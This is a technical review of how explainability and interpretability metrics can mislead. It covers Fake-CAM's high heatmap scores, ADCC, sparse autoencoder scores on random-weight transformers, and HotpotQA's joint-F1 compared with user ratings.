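El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods can change even when the metric stays the same. Their faithfulness metric replaces a record's top-ranked features with average values and correlates the effect on the output with the attributions. They applied it to standard and "protocol-aware" versions of four methods. The versions differ in the records that the method uses to query the model:

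- **LIME:** The standard version adds random noise to make its altered copies. The new one also draws on values from real traffic and then repairs any copy that breaks the rules of the network protocol.
- **SHAP:** The new version fills in missing features from records of harmless traffic, and one variant also repairs the resulting mixtures.
- **Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT:** Both methods compare the input with a reference record. The standard versions use a record of all zeros, and the new ones use a real training record close to the model's decision boundary.

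The table gives the average faithfulness scores for a neural network across four datasets.

| Method | Standard | Protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

SHAP stays first and LIME last, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT swap places. El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not give margins of error, so the swap may not be reliable. More strikingly, LIME's score changed sign in five of 12 comparisons across all the models, including all four with the neural network.

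The new version of LIME may have scored lower because the metric tests it on impossible traffic. The metric still replaces features with averages, which can produce traffic that breaks the rules, while the new version describes the model's behaviour on traffic that follows them. The lower score therefore may not mean that the new version is less faithful. El-Mahmoud and colleagues have not yet measured how often the metric produces impossible traffic.

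In six of the 12 comparisons, standard LIME scored a perfect 1 for stability, picking the same top features every time it ran. The protocol-aware version averaged 0.575 in those six and fell as low as 0.39, so the perfect scores depended on how LIME made its copies. El-Mahmoud and colleagues report faithfulness, stability and four other results separately, so that a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another.

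### A heatmap that ignores the model

When faithfulness tests disagree, users can at least tell that something is wrong. But Poppi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed that an explanation with no content can score very well on several metrics. Their Fake-CAM is a heatmap that gives all pixels but one the same weight. It is the same for every image and class, and would be the same for an untrained network, so it contains no information about the model.

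Fake-CAM does best on *Average Drop* and *Coherency*. To compute Average Drop, the tester multiplies each pixel by its weight in the heatmap, which darkens the unimportant areas, and records the percentage fall in the model's confidence. A fall from 0.90 to 0.72 is a drop of 20 per cent. Lower is better, because a good heatmap should keep whatever the model needs, but Average Drop doesn't penalise a heatmap for keeping everything. Fake-CAM changes a single pixel, so the model's confidence barely moves. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a heatmap made entirely of ones would get the best possible score.

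For Coherency, the tester runs the explanation method again on the masked image and correlates the new heatmap with the old one. Fake-CAM always produces the same heatmap, so the correlation is perfect. The one odd pixel is useful because the correlation is undefined for a completely uniform heatmap.

These are Fake-CAM's results in four of the published comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Metric | Better score | Fake-CAM |
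|---|---|---|
| Average Drop | Low | 0.15, 0.24, 0.38, 0.36 |
| Average Increase | High | 45.51, 45.37, 47.54, 43.98 |
| Coherency | High | 100 in all four |
| Deletion | Low | 32.87, 31.12, 38.06, 43.66 |
| Insertion | High | 35.70, 33.44, 38.72, 41.64 |
| Complexity | Low | 100 in all four |

A real heatmap could beat Fake-CAM by at most 0.38 points on Average Drop, where the best possible score is zero, and could only tie it on Coherency. Average Increase is the share of images for which masking raises the model's confidence. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) also counts Fake-CAM's results on this metric as nearly perfect, but they are well short of 100% and close to what one would expect if darkening one pixel raised or lowered the confidence roughly at random.

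*Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) credits Poppi and colleagues with showing that deletion and insertion are also easy to manipulate, but Fake-CAM's results are weak evidence for this. A good heatmap should have an insertion score well above its deletion score. Fake-CAM's insertion score is never more than three points above, and in the fourth comparison it is two points below. This makes sense, because a heatmap with equal weights gives no meaningful order for deleting pixels.

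### Combining the metrics

Poppi and colleagues proposed a single score, ADCC, to catch explanations like Fake-CAM. It adds a measure of *complexity*, based on the sum of the weights in the heatmap, so a heatmap that highlights everything gets the worst score. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three terms:

ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)),

with each metric on a scale from 0 to 1.

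A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. If Fake-CAM gives one of them a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1, then 1 − Complexity is 1/50,176. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three terms, so it can't be more than three times the smallest, and here it is about 0.00006. On the 100-point scale, this rounds to 0.01, the value Poppi and colleagues report in all four comparisons. An ordinary average of the same three terms would have given Fake-CAM about 67 out of 100.

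Combining metrics therefore blocks Fake-CAM, provided the combination includes complexity and a good result on one metric can't make up for a terrible result on another. Other researchers have adopted ADCC. *JAFAR* (2025), which introduces a way to sharpen a network's internal features, uses it because each metric captures a different aspect of a heatmap's quality.

A slightly better fake can still score well on ADCC. Imagine a heatmap that always highlights only the central 30 per cent of the image. Like Fake-CAM, it ignores the model completely, so its Coherency is perfect. Its Complexity is only 0.30. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so suppose the model's confidence falls by just 30 per cent. ADCC is then 0.78, and it would still be 0.68 if confidence fell by half. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* also reports that naive heatmaps can score well on Complexity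 and Average Drop at the same time.

ADCC can also give a faithful heatmap a low score. Suppose a model recognises forests by texture across the whole photograph, and a faithful heatmap has a complexity of 0.80, a Coherency of 0.95 and an Average Drop of 0.05. Its ADCC is 0.42, far below that of the fixed patch in the centre. The complexity term favours heatmaps that highlight a small area, whether or not the model relies on one.

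*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* calls for better metrics but for now relies mainly on ADCC, Average Increase and a third metric, which measures how far confidence drops when the tester removes the highlighted area. Fake-CAM would probably do well on this third metric too, since removing everything it highlights leaves one pixel. Adding metrics to a score only helps if they fail in different ways.

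Fake-CAM was a demonstration, but people have also deliberately manipulated explanations to hide a model's bias.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

An empty explanation is useless for predicting what the model will do. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use this to test explanations of models that use tabular data. With SHAP, for example, they compute attributions for many training records and draw a curve for each feature, relating its value to its average attribution. In the bank's case, the curve for debt might show a deduction of 18 points when debt is 48 per cent of income and none when it is 30 per cent. To predict the model's output for a new applicant, they read each feature's attribution off its curve, add up the attributions, and adjust for the average output.

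They then compare these predictions with the model's outputs on records held back for testing. The score is *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones. An explanation that gave every applicant the same attributions would be perfectly robust, but its curves would be flat and it would score about 0.

Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.80 on average and LIME 0.54. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, so that the deduction for heavy debt could be assigned to light debt, SHAP fell to −0.42 and LIME to −0.22.

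Selbæk and Hammer warn against a seemingly simpler version of this test, which predicts a new record's output from the total attributions of similar training records. SHAP guarantees that these totals are right, but someone could invent individual attributions that add up to the same totals, so the test would give real and fabricated explanations the same score.

They also tested other metrics on damaged explanations. They added increasing amounts of noise to each explanation, shuffled it as a final step, and counted how often each metric gave the undamaged version a better score. Random scoring would favor the undamaged version half the time.

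| Metric | Correct, all damage | Correct, shuffled only |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Induced predictor | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

Faithfulness correlation, an ablation test, did as well as the new method, and Selbæk and Hammer do not claim to have improved on it. Max-sensitivity, a robustness metric, was nearly as good, although the experiment did not include an empty explanation.

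Infidelity failed on shuffled explanations because it depends mostly on the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. Complexity and sparseness usually gave the damaged version a better score. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate importance on a few features, and random noise tends to inflate some features at the expense of others. ADCC uses a different formula for complexity, but its score also improves with concentration. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the experiment may favour their own metric, because they damaged the same curves it uses to make its predictions.

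### A poor explanation or an unexplainable model

A faithfulness score can be low because the explanation is poor or because no explanation of that type could describe the model well. Most feature attributions are additive, meaning they give each feature a contribution and add these up. But models can contain *interactions*, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

The bank model described earlier deducts ten points only when high debt and low income occur together. Suppose half the applicants have high debt, half have low income, and the two are independent. The best additive explanation gives everyone 2.5 points, then deducts five for high debt and five for low income. It is wrong by 2.5 points for every applicant, and its *R*² is 0.67. A careless explanation of a model with no interactions might also score 0.67, even though a perfect additive explanation was possible, so the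 score alone doesn't show whether a better additive explanation exists.

Selbæk and Hammer therefore report a second number, the share of the variation in a model's output that an additive description can reproduce. They calculate it from *partial dependence*, which sets one feature to a chosen value in many records, leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's outputs. They prove that when features are independent, adding the partial dependence curves gives the best additive description. In the bank example, the second number would be 0.67, so the explanation is as good as it can be.

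When features are correlated, this second number is no longer an upper limit. On the real datasets, 48 per cent of the scores for methods other than partial dependence were above it. To detect the problem, Selbæk and Hammer suggest adjusting the weight of each partial dependence curve to fit the model's outputs. If the features are independent, the adjustment should not improve the fit. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, it raised *R*² by 4 to 59 per cent, depending on the type of model.

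Correlation between features also affects which method scores higher. SHAP scored slightly lower than partial dependence on all five synthetic datasets with independent features, but higher on 12 of the 13 real ones. A high score also doesn't mean that people can use the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer note that a method could spread its information across forty features and do well on their test, yet be useless to a practitioner.

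## Automated interpretability scores on trained and untrained language models

Heatmaps and loan explanations relate a model's output to its input. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try instead to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, and they too rely on automated scores. They can check such a score by computing it for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the score stays high, it must depend on something other than what a network learns.

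### Features inside a language model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, which has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. A single entry is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that the model stores more concepts than the list has entries by giving each concept its own direction, which is a pattern across all the entries. This would work because only a few concepts come up at once.

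A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to recover these concepts. It converts the list *x* into a much longer list *z*, made up mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds *x* from *z*:

*z* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂,

where σ sets negative values to zero. The first step is the encoder and the second the decoder. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, which is the error in the rebuilt list plus a penalty for the total activity in *z*. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries of *z*. Each entry of *z* is a *feature*, a word that here means a pattern in the network's activity, not an input such as income. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, with between 80 and 320 of them active at a time.

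Nobody can inspect that many features by hand, so researchers have language models describe them and then test the descriptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an older version of this procedure. GPT-4 reads five passages that strongly activate a feature and suggests what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then uses the suggestion to predict the feature's activity on each token of ten other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

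In newer versions, a language model predicts only whether a feature fires. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, GPT-4o mini writes a description of a feature and then predicts which of 14 new passages activate it. Two of the passages are those that activate the feature most strongly, two are sampled with a weighting towards strong activation, and ten are chosen at random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

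This mix makes a fairly high score easy to get. Most features are inactive in most passages, so a judge that answered "no" every time would usually be right about the ten random passages and score about 0.71. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports an average of 0.84 for one of Google's published autoencoders, about 0.13 above that baseline. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that do not, so the same judge would score 0.5, and their scores are not comparable with the others. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variance of automated scores.

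### Random weights as a control

The control comes from research on heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heatmap depends on what a classifier has learned, destroying that learning should change it. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps at each stage. They also randomised each layer on its own. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

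The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and GradCAM, a class activation mapping method. Guided Backpropagation, which changes the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model or training data.

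Integrated gradients fell in between. Its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the class might now count against it. The rank correlation with the original heatmap was near zero with the signs included and much higher without them. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the heatmap for a real explanation.

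Adebayo and colleagues claimed only that a method that fails their test is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model, such as finding its errors. But a failure can reflect the test images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then passed, because its heatmaps highlighted the right object for the trained model and looked different for a random one. The test is also easy to pass, though Fake-CAM would fail it because its heatmap is the same for every network.

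### The score for an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to a score instead of an explanation. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on five variants of the network:

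- the trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- the same, except that the model kept its trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, and the matching weights at the output;
- a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time.

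The last variant was a control that should score no better than chance. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 describe and judge them. Their main test, *fuzzing*, marks tokens in a passage, and the judge uses the feature's description to decide whether the feature fires on them. The score is the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

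For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower than the trained one, which fits Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that automated scores could separate trained from random single-layer networks. The title of Heap and colleagues' paper is therefore too sweeping, though in the text they claim only that the scores are similar "in many settings".

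They publish the average scores as graphs, but also list scores for individual features of the largest model. The table summarises ten features for each of three variants, two from each of layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. Its averages are calculated from the listed scores.

| Network | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
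| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Ten features are too few to tell whether the trained network's features really score higher than the random network's. The random network's best feature, which fires on the word "record", scores 0.969, higher than eight of the ten from the trained network.

Some descriptions also score well despite looking wrong. In the trained network, a description about words starting with "Re" that suggest repetition or return scores 0.961, but the passages printed beside it contain names such as Kreep, Kreber and Kregen. In the random network, a description about the token "ol" scores 0.926, but its passages contain words such as "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". Fuzzing may give these descriptions high scores because the judge only has to tell correct marks from incorrect ones, and even a poor description can help with that.

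The score was also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues trained some very small autoencoders on the one-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many features as the network has entries and four active at a time. The standard autoencoders had 64 times as many features as entries and 32 active. The small ones rebuilt the network's activity much less accurately but received similar automated scores.

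### What did separate the networks

Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the network's activity also mostly failed to separate trained from random networks. A better measure was the *entropy* of the tokens that activate a feature. If *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token *t*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ. It is zero when the feature fires on only one token and grows as the activity spreads over more tokens.

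In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks it stayed low, because most of their features responded to one or a few tokens. The "record" feature has an entropy of 0.001. A feature from the same layer of the trained network scores 0.957 with an entropy of 0.414, and responds to numbers used as identifiers in addresses and formal documents.

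Entropy has to be read alongside the automated score, because the noise control had consistently high entropy even though its features made no sense. Among the random networks, features with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained network had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Averaging scores across all features hides this difference, because it counts a detector for a single word as much as a detector for an abstract concept.

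### Describable, learned and used

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model that screens loan applications takes religion into account. An autoencoder finds a feature with a high score and a description that mentions religion. Heap and colleagues found a similar feature in a network that had learned nothing, because all its weights were random. That feature fires on the word "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name Hans Christian Andersen, and its description includes nouns related to religion.

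Such features are unsurprising. If a network receives different numbers for "Christian" and "record", its later activity will usually differ too, whether or not the network has been trained. Heap and colleagues show this for a simple case. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of underlying causes and each column of *D* is the direction for one cause. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but not the sparse causes, so an autoencoder can still search for them. Language fits this case well because any particular word is rare.

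Random networks may also make their inputs sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed ordinary random noise through a small untrained network, an autoencoder needed far fewer active features to represent the output than to represent the input. They leave open which of the two effects explains their results. In chess, where useful concepts such as a fork are not necessarily rare, Karvonen and others found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

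One defence of the score is that the random network really does contain a pattern that responds to "record", and the description of it is accurate, so a score for the accuracy of descriptions ought to be high. Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs. On that reading the score is valid, but only for a narrower claim than researchers often use it to support. It measures how well a short description predicts a feature's activity. The auditor also needs to know whether the model learned the feature and whether the feature affects the output, and the score measures neither. To test for an effect, the auditor would have to change the feature's activity and see whether the model's decisions change.

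### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder's weights, which determine when each feature fires. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

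The soft-frozen version had an average automated score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder of the same design. (The paper's abstract gives 0.87.) It also did about as well in a test of causal editing, which copies feature values from one word to another. For example, copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

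Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard metrics can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. But the soft-frozen version is not very random, because its constraint leaves room for a good deal of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given concept. The encoder's learning was also unconstrained.

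The stricter versions did worse on most tests. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had an automated score above 0.7. With a random decoder, the causal editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62 at the higher activity levels, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. These metrics can evidently detect some kinds of failure. *Sparse probing*, which tests how well a single feature predicts a known concept such as the sentiment of a review, could not detect even the random decoder. In one comparison, the random decoder and full training both scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of features, one is likely to correlate with the concept by chance.

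Artificial data gave clearer evidence against relying on reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues generated activity from 3,200 known features and trained four autoencoder designs to recover them. One design accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance in the data, but its learned features closely matched only three of the known ones. Another, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three designs recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, although all four still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance.

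### From proxy scores to practical tasks

A score that can't identify a random network might still help researchers choose between autoencoders for practical work. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Their eight tests include the automated score, reconstruction, and tasks such as removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model or stopping a profession classifier from relying on gender.

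They found that gains on the usual proxy scores did not reliably carry over to other tests. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts in nested groups, was slightly worse than its main alternatives at reconstructing activity with few active features. But it was the best design on five of the eight tests at the activity levels researchers normally use, so choosing by reconstruction alone would have meant rejecting it.

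The automated score could mislead in a similar way. It generally rose as Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, but for most designs a fault called *feature absorption* got worse. For example, a feature for words starting with S might fire on 95 per cent of such words and miss the rest because more specific features fire on them instead. A judge who sees four passages, all chosen because the feature fires in them, is unlikely to notice these gaps. An auditor who relied on the feature to find every case of something would miss some of them.

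Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight tests into one score because any weights would be arbitrary and the metrics differ in scale and noise.

Chanin, who had worked on the benchmark, later repeated six of its tests with different random seeds and at different stages of an autoencoder's training. Two of them often gave lower scores as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. These were the gender test and a related test of whether removing the features for one profession leaves the others unaffected. Chanin recommends against using either to evaluate autoencoders. Both were among the five tests on which the Matryoshka design did best, so the evidence for its practical advantage is weaker than it seemed in 2025.

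The automated score was much steadier, varying by only about 0.5 per cent between repeated runs on the same autoencoder. A difference of 0.016 between two single runs was enough to rule out noise from the random seed. Yet the score could not reliably separate variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting. Chanin also points out that a metric can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. He checked other metrics against artificial data with known features, but could not check the automated score this way because it needs real text to describe.

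### Newer metrics and the control

*CE-Bench* (2025) proposes a metric that adds a contrastive score to an independence score and subtracts a penalty, α times the autoencoder's sparsity. The paper tests a range of values for α and selects the one that agrees best with existing methods. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a substitute, but it gives no reason to expect the new metric to pass a control that the existing ones fail. If the automated score is as high for a random network as for a trained one, a metric that matched it perfectly would have the same problem.

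Chanin found that the most reliable metric was an enlarged version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. It gave consistent results and could distinguish very different autoencoders. However, the original version gave the same score to an autoencoder with a random decoder as to a trained one, so the enlarged version needs the same comparison before a high score can count as evidence of learned features.

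Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both recommend routinely reporting such controls, which would make an existing score more informative without changing its formula. An average of 0.88 means little if a random network gets 0.87, but much more if it gets 0.60. But researchers have to repeat the comparison for each model and scoring procedure, because the gap between trained and random networks depended on model size.

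## The HotpotQA leaderboard: one ranking score compared with users' ratings

Researchers have to ask people whether a higher score means a better explanation for the person reading it, because comparing a trained network with a random one can't show this. HotpotQA, a public competition for systems that answer questions and cite their evidence, is well suited to this because it has ranked dozens of systems by one score since 2018. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), Schuff, Adel and colleagues had people rate ten of these systems and compared the ratings with the score.

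### Answering a question and citing the evidence

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built the *HotpotQA* dataset from Wikipedia. They showed paid online workers two paragraphs from different articles and asked them to write a question that needs both. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, known as *supporting facts*. This produced about 113,000 questions. In the version of the competition that Schuff and colleagues studied, a system receives the two paragraphs shuffled among eight others on similar subjects. It must return the answer and the supporting facts, which serve as its explanation.

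One question asks for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The two supporting facts are that Ghanzi is in the middle of the Kalahari Desert and that the desert covers 900,000 km². One system answered correctly but cited only the first fact, along with an irrelevant sentence about the size of Ghanzi.

The ranking score, *joint-F1*, compares a system's output with the crowdworkers' answer and facts. *Precision* is the share of what the system returned that is correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct material that it returned. Both are calculated on words for the answer and on sentences for the facts, then multiplied:

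*P* = *P*(answer) × *P*(facts), *R* = *R*(answer) × *R*(facts), joint-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The Ghanzi answer has a precision and recall of 1. The system cited two sentences, one of which is among the two supporting facts, so precision and recall for the facts are both 0.5. Joint-F1 is therefore 0.5. The leaderboard averages Joint-F1 over 7,405 test questions.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) use this output in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* to show that joint-F1 can reward a useless explanation. The explanation omits the only sentence that contains the figure, so a reader can't check the answer. Joint-F1 can also penalize a useful explanation. Suppose the system had mistaken the town's area for the desert's and cited only the sentence where it found that figure. The reader would spot the mistake at once, but joint-F1 would be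 0 because the crowdworkers had not marked that sentence.

One advantage of multiplying is that a system can't do well by neglecting either half of the task. The leaderboard includes a 2021 system with an answer-F1 of 0.80 that cited exactly the right sentences for only 1.1 per cent of questions. Its joint-F1 is 0.53, while S2G-large, with equally good answers and better citations, gets 0.72. *Compiled Memory* (2026), which tests a way of improving the instructions given to a language model, still uses joint-F1 as its main measure on HotpotQA for this reason. An early version of its method improved the answers but worsened the choice of supporting facts.

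However, *Compiled Memory* defines joint-F1 differently, as the answer's F1 multiplied by the facts' F1. If a system answered "900000" without the unit and cited both supporting facts plus one unnecessary sentence, the leaderboard's formula would give 0.57 and *Compiled Memory*'s would give 0.53. Scores with the same name are therefore not always comparable.

### Checking that the answer is in the explanation

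The Ghanzi output has two faults that Schuff, Adel and Vu found repeatedly. The system used a fact without citing it, and it cited a fact unrelated to its answer. Many systems of the time chose the answer and the facts in separate parts of the network, each trained to match the crowdworkers. Nothing ensured that a system based its answer on the sentences it cited, so it could have a high joint-F1 and still give unfaithful explanations. The 2022 study assumes that explanations are faithful and looks only at qualities that people can judge without access to the model.

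To measure how well answers and explanations fit together, the 2020 paper introduced the *answer-location score*, or LocA:

LocA = *I*/(*A* + *O*),

where *A* is the number of answers, *I* is the number that appear inside the cited sentences and *O* is the number that appear outside them. If 80 of 100 answers are inside and 20 are outside, LocA is 80/120, or 0.67. The calculation doesn't use the crowdworkers' annotations, so it can give credit to an explanation of a wrong answer.

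The same paper tested a network that, before answering, discards every sentence it has not selected. The share of answers outside the explanation fell from 11.6 to 1.5 per cent, and LocA rose from 0.60 to 0.71. Joint-F1 fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51, so the leaderboard would have ranked the new network lower. But in a user study, the paper's new models made people better at judging whether an answer was correct.

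LocA's obvious weakness is that a system can get a perfect score by citing everything. Schuff and colleagues' 2022 study included a system that gave the crowdworkers' answers and cited every sentence in all ten paragraphs, about 41 sentences and 924 words per question. Its LocA was 0.998, which rounds to the 1.00 in their ranking. Its Joint-F1 was only 0.12, because almost none of the sentences it cited were supporting facts.

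Real systems can benefit from a milder version of this. One training change in the 2020 paper raised LocA from 0.60 to 0.68, but the precision of the cited facts fell from 78 to 67 per cent while their recall rose from 85 to 93 per cent. Some of the LocA gain may have come from citing more sentences.

### What 75 people thought

In their 2022 study, Schuff and colleagues used the predictions of ten systems that researchers had submitted between 2019 and 2022. They added five synthetic systems, including one that returned the answers and facts crowdworkers had supplied for HotpotQA, and others that replaced the answers, the facts or both with random ones. They then recruited 75 crowdworkers in the United States and assigned five to each system. Each person rated one system's output on 25 questions from a pool of 100.

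For each question, participants rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide if it was correct (utility), and whether the explanation helped them understand how the model reached the answer (consistency). The researchers also timed them. At the end, participants rated the system's usability and how much mental effort it took.

The study compares these ratings with the automatic scores using *Kendall's tau*. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Joint-F1 had a tau of 0.56 with consistency, 0.52 with answer correctness, 0.50 with usability, 0.37 with utility, 0.19 with low mental effort and zero with speed. Most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5, and Schuff and colleagues conclude that the connection is weak. They cite similar results from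 two earlier studies of written explanations, in which the best automatic scores had average correlations of 0.29 and 0.39 with people's ratings.

Of the 15 automatic scores in the study, Joint-F1 nevertheless had the highest correlation with each of those first four ratings. LocA's correlations were only 0.40 with usability and 0.25 with utility.

The ratings are also noisy. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.30 for utility and 0.33 for consistency. Even an ideal score could not closely match the ratings of people who disagree this much. Schuff and colleagues reply that they wanted to record how people perceive explanations, not to produce clean labels. That is a fair reason to collect such ratings, but the noise still limits the correlations.

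Averaging each system's five usability ratings removes some of the noise. Nine of the ten submitted systems have an official joint-F1, which gives 36 pairs to compare. Joint-F1 and average usability agree on the order of 25 pairs and disagree on five, and six pairs tie on usability. All five disagreements are among four systems with a joint-F1 between 0.71 and 0.74. Joint-F1 therefore seems useful for separating poor systems from good ones, but not for ranking several good ones, which is what people mostly use the top of a leaderboard for.

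### Joint-F1 and the four factors

Schuff and colleagues also ran a *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying factors that would explain why some measurements rise and fall together. Each measurement has a *loading* on a factor, which is its correlation with it. The analysis assigned the scores and ratings to four factors:

| Factor | Automatic scores | Human measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer scores | Answer correctness |
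| 2 | Supporting-fact scores, joint-F1, joint exact match | None |
| 3 | Joint precision, joint recall, LocA | Consistency, usability, utility, completion time |
| 4 | Number of words, number of facts | None |

The answer scores seem to measure what people mean by a correct answer. They load on the first factor at 0.97 or higher, and the human rating of correctness loads on it at 0.80. But joint-F1 shares no factor with any human rating, which Schuff and colleagues treat as strong evidence against the score.

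This evidence is weaker than it looks, because joint-F1 combines joint precision and joint recall, which are both in the same factor as the ratings. Joint-F1 and joint precision put systems in almost the same order (their tau is 0.95), yet the analysis assigned them to different factors. The published table lists each measurement under only one factor. Joint-F1's loading on the second factor is 0.55, so that factor accounts for only about 30 per cent of its variation (0.55 squared). Some of the rest could well be shared with the ratings, since joint-F1 correlates with consistency and usability more strongly than LocA does. The choice of four factors was not clear-cut either, since only four of the 14 methods for choosing the number supported it, although no other number had more support.

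### Rankings that conflict

Schuff and colleagues ranked 14 of the systems by several criteria. These are some of the positions:

| System | Joint-F1 | LocA | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' answers and facts | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| FE2H on ALBERT | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| AMGN | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Longformer | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| S2G-large | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| HGN | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Crowdworkers' answers, every sentence | 11 | 2 | 8 |

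Most surprisingly, the crowdworkers' own answers and facts come first on joint-F1 but ninth on usability, below even the system that cites every sentence. (The paper's text gives eighth, but its table gives ninth.) Schuff and colleagues see this as a sign that participants did not need what HotpotQA's designers had assumed they would.

But the differences in usability are tiny. The questionnaire has four items on a seven-point scale, so five participants can give a system up to 120 points. The crowdworkers' answers and facts got 100 points, the system that cites every sentence got 103, and four of the submitted systems got 104. Four more points would have moved the crowdworkers' version from ninth to joint fourth. Because each participant saw only one system, one strict or generous person could easily account for that gap.

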